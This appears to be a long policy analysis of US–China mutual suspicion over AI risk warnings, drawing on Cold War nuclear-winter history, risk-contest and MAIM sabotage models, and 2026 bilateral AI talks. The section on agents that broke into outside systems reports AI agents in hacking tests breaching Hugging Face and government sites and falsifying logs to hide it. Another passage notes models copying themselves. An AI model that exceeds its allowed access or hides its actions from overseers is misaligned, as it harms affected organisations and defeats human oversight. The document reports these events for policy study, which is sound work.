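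Tretyakov had not taken part in any of this. The writer Matt Ridley notes that Tretyakov relied on what colleagues told him and on research he did at the Soviet spy school. One of the supposedly faked studies concerned dust storms in the Karakum desert, but the scientist he named, Kirill Kondratyev, had worked there in a genuine research programme. The order of events also weakens his account, because Crutzen, Birks and the American team had published their own physical reasoning and calculations.

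The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) describes Soviet research as "derived almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models," a line that the blog *higher education and national security* (2011) cites against Tretyakov's story. If that description is right, the KGB is unlikely to have invented the theory, though it could still have promoted it. According to Semafor's *Russia to target Americans with ‘nuclear winter’ propaganda, Estonia intelligence says*, a declassified CIA study found that the KGB had tried to use the threat of nuclear winter to persuade the West to reduce its arsenals. Most Soviet publications also continued to ignore later projections of milder cooling, some of them by Soviet scientists.

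Whether Soviet leaders believed the theory is much harder to say. The 1984 assessment drew on a Soviet scientist who had recently defected, and it claimed a fairly good understanding of the research. But the scope note in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* says that the leaders' private views were unknown. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. By then he had reason to present himself favorably, but his memory is at least as reliable as Tretyakov's second-hand report.

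The Soviet government probably publicised the Western finding that nuclear war would severely cool the climate because the finding suited it. That motive has almost no bearing on whether the finding was correct. In 1986 American scientists using a better model found much weaker cooling, but climate models from 2007 onwards have again produced severe cooling after a large war, and researchers still argue about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* predicted that Russia would revive the theme in 2025, and called the theory part of a KGB disinformation operation. That description confuses the science with Moscow's use of it. An American official who made the same mistake in 1984 might have rejected a sound warning because the Soviet government was promoting it.

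### Chinese suspicion of American warnings

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He urged the United States to seek international limits with Beijing, but his plan would have begun by slowing American companies together and holding China back.

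Chinese state media concentrated on the second part. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes an editorial in the state-owned *China Daily* that called the executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of fearmongering and vicious competition. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* describes an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that made a broader complaint. He warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards. Chen's article didn't mention the American proposal.

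But on 14 September, the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework that contained a similar warning. The framework described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and said that AI might develop beyond what humans can anticipate and control. Chinese officials therefore seem to accept at least some of the danger that Amodei described, and to object mainly to his motives and terms. If so, a proposal that did not begin with restrictions on China would do more to win them over than further evidence that AI is dangerous. However, one paragraph in a technical framework is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes, and Chen's article was mostly about political control, hostile propaganda and foreign spying.

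*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argues that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect their market position, since they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Their behavior is a fair test of whether they had given anything up to support the warning, but it is weak evidence of whether they meant it. The worried state in the table also races as long as it expects its rival to race, so a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown could keep accelerating until it got one, just as an insincere company would.

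Sometimes a state interprets a rival's actions in a way that no evidence could contradict. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who reject any moratorium share the aim of containing China. If both positions are containment, it is hard to think of an American policy that these experts would accept as concern about safety. Acheson's 1949 testimony about NATO similarly made any objection from Moscow look like guilt.

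Chinese commentators can also use the danger for their own purposes. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes a *Global Times* editorial warning that removing China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". That could be true, since Chinese researchers might find flaws that others missed, but a government short of chips would also want others to believe it.

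### American suspicion at home and abroad

President Trump rejected both the warning and the people giving it. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were "all a hoax". *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) reports that he said those raising the alarm were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, which could mean political opponents "and also China". He conceded that the country had to be "a little bit careful". Online he wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy".

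Chinese state media thought the slowdown was meant to hurt China, while Trump suspected it would help China. Each suspicion was plausible for a different version of the plan. If American companies slowed down alone, China would gain ground, but if they slowed down with strict export controls in place, the United States might keep its lead.

Other American officials have doubted the companies' motives on commercial grounds. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance found it "a bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would favour it over smaller competitors. A large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one, so its call for regulation is weak evidence that it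 fears AI, though it may both fear AI and want the commercial advantage.

Washington has treated Chinese proposals on AI governance with similar distrust. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* records a question from China's state television about claims that Beijing was using its Shanghai AI conference to win over developing countries and gain dominance. A government can want both influence over the rules and rules that work.

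Surveys, though only a rough guide, suggest that Trump's dismissal does not describe American opinion well. In a poll of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that over half of both the American public and American AI experts worried that the government would regulate AI too little, although the experts were far more optimistic about AI's benefits.

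Chinese respondents are more positive about AI in general. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI products and services did more good than harm. This may make Americans suspect that China will never slow down, although the question was about products people already use, and someone can like a chatbot and still fear a system that nobody can switch off. Neither survey shows what the senior officials who would decide whether to race believe.

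### What makes a warning believable

A warning is more credible if it hurts the person who gives it. Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that Huang called him courageous but said that such predictions had no basis in science. Both judgements can be reasonable, since giving up a job is good evidence that Coxon believed what he said, but he could still be wrong.

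A government can back up its warning by stopping one of its own projects or dropping a demand that favours it. This is a costly signal in Kydd's sense only if a government that did not believe the warning would refuse to do the same. An American offer to relax chip controls in return for joint safety limits would probably impress Beijing more than another speech. But relaxing the controls would also give more computing power to China, which Washington distrusts, and if China used the chips to race, the danger would increase.

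Evidence from real incidents lets a rival judge the danger without having to trust the government giving the warning. If an AI system had evaded its developers' controls, one government could show the other the records, and the other could try to reproduce the failure in its own systems. But the records might reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets, so the first government would be tempted to edit them, and the second would know that. The rival may also wrongly conclude that only the other side's engineers are careless, which would strengthen its belief that its own system is safer and that it should deploy first. And an incident that developers contained is weak evidence of how much harm an uncontained one would do. Trump called the danger a hoax after several months in which AI agents had repeatedly acted outside their intended limits.

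A warning is harder to dismiss as propaganda when experts from both countries agree on it. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an American and a Chinese AI model could each create a separate running copy of itself when given suitable software tools. Because the report came from a Chinese university, a Chinese official could not easily call it an American invention. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed a joint statement in Shanghai on keeping advanced AI under human control.

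Agreement between rival states' experts is stronger evidence if they worked independently. Soviet confirmation of nuclear winter impressed many people in the West, but it added little if the Soviet scientists had used American models and data, because they would have repeated any errors in them. Experts may also be unable to speak freely. In the late 1980s Soviet and Western scholars produced a book on ending the threat of nuclear war, published in New York and Moscow with the same content in English and Russian. The Foundation for Global Community, whose predecessor supported the project in the West, says its Soviet supporter was a committee led by Evgeni Velikhov, Gorbachev's science adviser. That link gave the scholars access to Soviet leaders but also gave Western sceptics a reason to discount the book.

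Velikhov also helped to arrange one of the best examples of restraint that a rival could check. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same, but the United States continued its tests. The following summer Velikhov let American scientists from a private environmental group into a secret area near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. They set up seismometers there that could detect an underground explosion, so that the Soviet Union could prove it had stopped testing.

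The Reagan administration still called the moratorium propaganda. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and could easily wait, while the United States needed to test new weapons. An American official could accept the seismometers' readings that the ground near the test site was quiet and still believe that Moscow had stopped because it had no urgent tests to carry out. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

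## Can a state turn the common danger into a threat?

A state that fails to persuade its rival of a danger can still use that danger to pressure the rival. It can keep raising the risk of a shared disaster until the rival gives way, or it can threaten to attack the project it fears. Nuclear strategists worked out the first method during the Cold War, and since 2025 analysts have debated whether the second would work for advanced AI.

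### Contests in risk

During the Cold War, a threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin was hard to believe, because the state that carried it out would probably have been destroyed too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed a different kind of threat, one that leaves something to chance. A state that would never choose disaster can still take a step, such as a blockade, after which both sides may lose control of events. He described the brink as a slope where people may slip, rather than a cliff from which they would have to jump. To prevail, the threatening state only has to tolerate the shared risk for longer than its rival does.

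The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of such contests, notably in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). Each state has a limit, the largest chance of disaster it would accept in order to win instead of giving way. Suppose that winning is worth +10, giving way −10 and disaster −D. A state should accept a chance of disaster p only if

10(1 − p) − pD ≥ −10,

or if p is at most 20/(10 + D). A rival that cares half as much about the dispute, with +5 for winning and −5 for giving way, has a limit of 10/(5 + D).

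| Disaster cost | Limit of the state with more at stake | Limit of its rival | Expected harm to each from a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 90 | 20% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| D = 190 | 10% | 5.1% | 3.8 |
| D = 390 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.8 |

If the two take turns and each step is riskier than the last, the rival reaches its limit first. If it knows this in advance, it should give way almost at once. Crises become dangerous in Powell's models because neither side knows the other's limit. Both may keep going in the hope that the other will stop, and the more determined side does not always win.

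A larger disaster makes each step more coercive. A 2 per cent risk uses up about a fifth of the rival's limit when D is 90 and about four-fifths when D is 390. But the larger disaster also raises the step's expected harm more than fourfold and leaves less room for error. If the real risk were 6 per cent, it would be within both states' limits at D = 90 but above both at D = 390, where each state would have run a risk it considered worse than giving way.

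James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by taking risks. Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make it give up its own. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any outside government cares about removing him.

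Such an auction also favours the side that fears disaster less. If the state with more at stake puts D at 390 and its rival puts it at 90, the highest risks they will accept are 5 and 10.5 per cent respectively, so the rival can outlast it. A government that expects a contest of risk-taking over AI therefore has a reason to sound unworried, whatever its own scientists tell it.

In principle, a state could cut back its safety tests until its rival lifted export controls, but this would be a clumsy way to bargain. A concession would not bring back an AI system that had already escaped, whereas a state can lift a blockade once its rival concedes. It would also be very hard to tell whether dropping a test had added 2 or 6 per cent to the risk.

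### The threat to stop a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. They expect a state to fear a rival's superintelligence project, and want it stopped, whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.

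"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states would threaten to disable any AI project that seemed to be a bid for dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. The attacks could range from covert interference with the training of an AI system, through open cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. If every such bid is likely to fail, no state has much reason to make one, and all would have to develop AI more slowly.

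The two-state example shows when this could work. With D at 60, a state that races alone expects +3 and its restrained rival expects −15, of which 9 comes from probable defeat and 6 from the risk of disaster. Suppose the restrained state can sabotage the project with a 50% chance of stopping it. If the project is stopped, both states get 0. Sabotage may also start a war, and the table includes each side's average loss from that risk.

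| | State that races | State that held back |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | +3 | −15 |
| Sabotage, no risk of war | +1.5 | −7.5 |
| Sabotage, war risk costs 5 | −3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sabotage, war risk costs 10 | −8.5 | −17.5 |

Sabotage that carries no risk of war doesn't deter the racing state, which at worst gets a payoff of 0, the same as if it had held back. If the risk of war lowers both states' payoffs by 5, the threat works, because the racing state would do better to hold back and the other state would rather attack than do nothing. If it lowers them by 10, the threat is a bluff, because an attack would leave the attacker worse off than letting the race continue. The threat is both believable and strong enough to deter only when the reduction is between 1.5 and 7.5.

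If D were zero, this range would disappear, because one state would lose exactly what the other gained. The common danger creates the range by making the race less attractive to the racing state and more alarming to its rival. Sabotage deters as Schelling's threat does, by leaving something to chance, because in this example the racing state fears a possible war more than losing its project.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence is better than racing because it would slow both sides down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual threats of sabotage could become the default without any agreement, but that it is very uncertain how stable they would be.

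### Would sabotage deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in March 2025 that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival wrecks it. The second row of the table shows the same outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and might avoid the most provocative methods. They also argue that superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other with or without their proposal, which is meant to make those attacks more limited and predictable.

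The threat depends on an attack having a good chance of stopping the project. In the example, if that chance falls below one in six, no level of war risk both deters the racing state and leaves the other willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think large data centres are easy targets, because they give off too much heat to hide readily underground and depend on a fragile supply of chips. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Each could be right for a time, because a few large sites may matter most at first, and a state that feared sabotage could later spread its work out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

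A rival also needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, as a red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney respond that a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds the proposed red lines unclear and hard to monitor.

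Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can also deter. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about threats in general, but a cyberattack that cut power across the United States would be obvious within minutes. When a laboratory hands more and more of its research to AI systems, there is no single event for outsiders to react to.

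AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, explains how a government could misjudge its rival's progress. It might see a large purchase of chips and conclude the rival was close to superintelligence, when the chips were for an ordinary cloud computing service. Or it might watch the data centres and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide progress of this kind, and its rival's spies may steal the methods they were sent to monitor.

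Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But a government that has promised to attack when it sees certain signs will do more harm when it misreads them.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might be unable to tell who had attacked it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this doesn't matter, because a project's owner can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But they want states to begin with mild attacks that communicate growing alarm. For that to work, the victim has to recognise the damage as sabotage and know which government did it. Otherwise it might blame a faulty chip, or retaliate against the wrong country.

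The prospect of sabotage may also make a state hurry. Mazarr argues that a state could prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before the attack came, so it would gain by racing past the point where it is vulnerable. Arnold describes each side striking early because it expects the other to strike, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A state that hurries does less testing, so a threat meant to prevent loss of control could make it more likely.

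In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the odds for the case in which the United States leads. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China would take action that delayed American development by at least six months, and 60 per cent likely that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a threat can fail even if each step of the argument is more likely than not.

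### Nuclear weapons protect both sides

Much of the fear behind MAIM is that superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. More intelligence would not supply information the attacker lacked, such as which plan a general had chosen by a private coin toss.

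The defender could also use decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered by sea or smuggled in beforehand by agents. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing forces and that efforts to restore them could be dangerous. But he doubts that a leader could be confident enough of success to attempt a disarming strike.

If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI loses much of its main motive for sabotaging the leader's project, because both states remain vulnerable to nuclear attack. Its threat of sabotage is also weaker, because the leader could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

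Nuclear deterrence offers much less protection against loss of control over AI than against a rival state. A government can deter its rival's leaders by threatening their cities, but an AI system that has escaped its developers may have no cities to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own. A state could accept everything he says about nuclear deterrence and still want to stop a reckless AI project abroad.

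### Three ways to avert an attack

In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers how the owner of an AI project could discourage a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival before it becomes more dangerous. He stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. A false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could be enough to start a war.

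| Approach | What the owner does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hides, hardens or duplicates its facilities, or weakens the rival's means of attack first | Expensive, and an attacker can choose whatever remains exposed |
| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | Hard to believe for small attacks, and weak if the attacker expects to stay anonymous |
| Reassure and reward | Shares technology or information, or leaves itself open to punishment | Old suspicions change slowly, and either side can break a promise |

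A government will probably combine these methods, but they can conflict. It cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Striking first at the rival's weapons would confirm the rival's worst fears. Mueller finds fewer conflicts in measures such as backup facilities and better ways of tracing a cyberattack, because they add little to a state's power to attack. He also notes that China might not want to attack at all if it expected to copy American systems and make better use of them.

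Mazarr draws on the first and third approaches. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up in AI, improves its intelligence on the other and protects its own systems and society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Their strategy is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs the projects to stay vulnerable.

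Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. His alternative, good protection, suits a world in which AI improves gradually and both sides stay roughly level, as he expects. Frightened governments would then have less reason to hurry. But if one were about to lose control of a very powerful system, that protection would make it harder for outsiders to stop it.

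### Why the threat needs an assurance

A state that threatens sabotage to prevent a disaster may appear to be protecting its position in the race. If the United States leads and threatens a Chinese project, China will probably conclude that the aim is to keep it behind. Americans can interpret Chinese caution the same way. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas of AI and gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

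A state's reaction to the threat can also start the spiral. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival protects its project and rejects demands for openness despite mild sabotage, others will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Yet a government that wanted only security would also protect a project that foreigners had begun to attack. Its rival would then take this defense as proof of aggression and escalate its attacks.

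A threat can work only if the target believes it will be better off complying. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the difficulty of convincing it the assurance dilemma. In the example, when the war risk subtracts 5 from a state's payoff, a state that races despite the threat expects a payoff of −3.5. If it holds back and the other side attacks anyway, it expects −5, so it should race if it thinks an attack is more than 70 per cent likely even after it complies. It would lose far more if the other side used the pause to race ahead alone, because its expected payoff would then be −15.

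The threatening state can show good faith by stopping the same kind of work at home. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. If China kept racing while sabotaging American projects, the United States would probably escalate.

Promising restraint is harder after one side has won. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a strict limit. A state with a decisive advantage could also remove the rule. Mueller thinks such promises work best when both sides keep receiving benefits that stop if either misbehaves.

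Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will give rivals a reason to accept inspections, which could in time supplement spying and sabotage. The threat would remain to enforce whatever the rivals agreed. Inspectors could confirm that a state had stopped a dangerous project, giving its rival less reason to attack. But Mueller warns that openness also tends to make an attack easier. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is idle also learns where it is and how well it is protected, so a state that still expects sabotage has a good reason to keep inspectors out.

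## What have the United States and China done about their shared fear of uncontrolled AI?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and an incident channel through which each government could warn the other of a dangerous accident. They do not inspect each other's AI projects, which would be a much bigger step. In the same months as the agreement, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips, and Beijing promised more support for Chinese ones.

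### From nuclear launch decisions to AI models

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

The two countries found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use them. The statement required almost no sacrifice, since neither state was known to want a machine making that decision, and it gave neither a way to check on the other. It also concerned weapons that the two governments own and command, whereas most advanced AI belongs to companies.

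AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. Rivals can discuss that danger more comfortably than loss of control, because neither has to admit that its own companies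 might cause it.

The rivalry continued around the summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that the White House had accused Chinese entities, in a memo, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned competition over technology.

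Experts from both countries had already worked on some of the vocabulary. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants in an unofficial dialogue used specific scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers and compare what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). According to a May 2026 summary in the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

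### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Other OpenAI agents entered American government websites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

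The companies could still stop their agents, so none of this was loss of control in the full sense. But OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent that week investigating an attack by American software that nobody in Washington could explain.

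Officials arguing for talks cited this kind of event more than any single case. Bessent spoke of serious incidents and of misunderstandings between the two countries. The clearest Chinese explanation came in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It argued that if a model escapes or gets out of control, both governments need to know immediately and judge how serious it is. In May the two governments had worried mainly about outsiders getting hold of the models, but by the autumn they were also discussing what the models might do by themselves.

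### One agreement with two names

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held a dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September as the first under the two countries' trade negotiations. The two countries had already held AI talks outside those negotiations. The same round also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

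The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September, and China's state news agency followed the next day. The table compares the American terms, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the terms in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Xinhua, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
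| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts are nearly identical in substance, but they use different terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, while researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The difference could matter if the two governments argue about what the channel covers. If an ordinary AI agent shut down a hospital,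 that would clearly be an AI incident, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting it could say that nothing superintelligent was involved.

The negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, have access to their leaders and meet regularly, unlike the diplomats and technical experts of 2024. But they also bargain over tariffs, farm sales and chips, and either could be tempted to trade progress on AI safety for something else.

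### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent described the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the channel would let either government promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

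Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi said that China and the United States should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on limits to AI's role in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

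This agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. No written statement from the meeting mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Bessent did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply accepted it.

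The officials' dialogue was a separate meeting, and it is unclear whether it took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that the officials had met. They may have postponed the meeting or held it without publicity. China's commerce ministry had announced the September round within days, so the lack of news is a mild sign that there was little to report.

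### What the channel still lacks

The two governments had agreed to warn each other, but Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

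The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it happened to a similar platform in China, but it might not meet Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

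A low threshold for reporting AI accidents would produce more warnings, and the staff would get used to exchanging them, as those at the American and Soviet risk reduction centres did. But frequent reports would show a rival where a company's security was weak. A high threshold would reveal less, but the staff might use the channel for the first time during a disaster.

Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the same gaps. A person involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. According to the account, they needed to decide what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The last item would be the hardest to enforce, since a rival can hide an accident.

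Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Triolo says that before the two countries can agree on a threshold for notifying each other, each needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. A Californian law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a warning meant to prevent a crisis. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI system can behave dangerously inside its developer's laboratory before it causes one. Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could move ahead of the federal government and build some trust. California could improve its own reporting rules, but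 it cannot commit the federal government to share that information with China.

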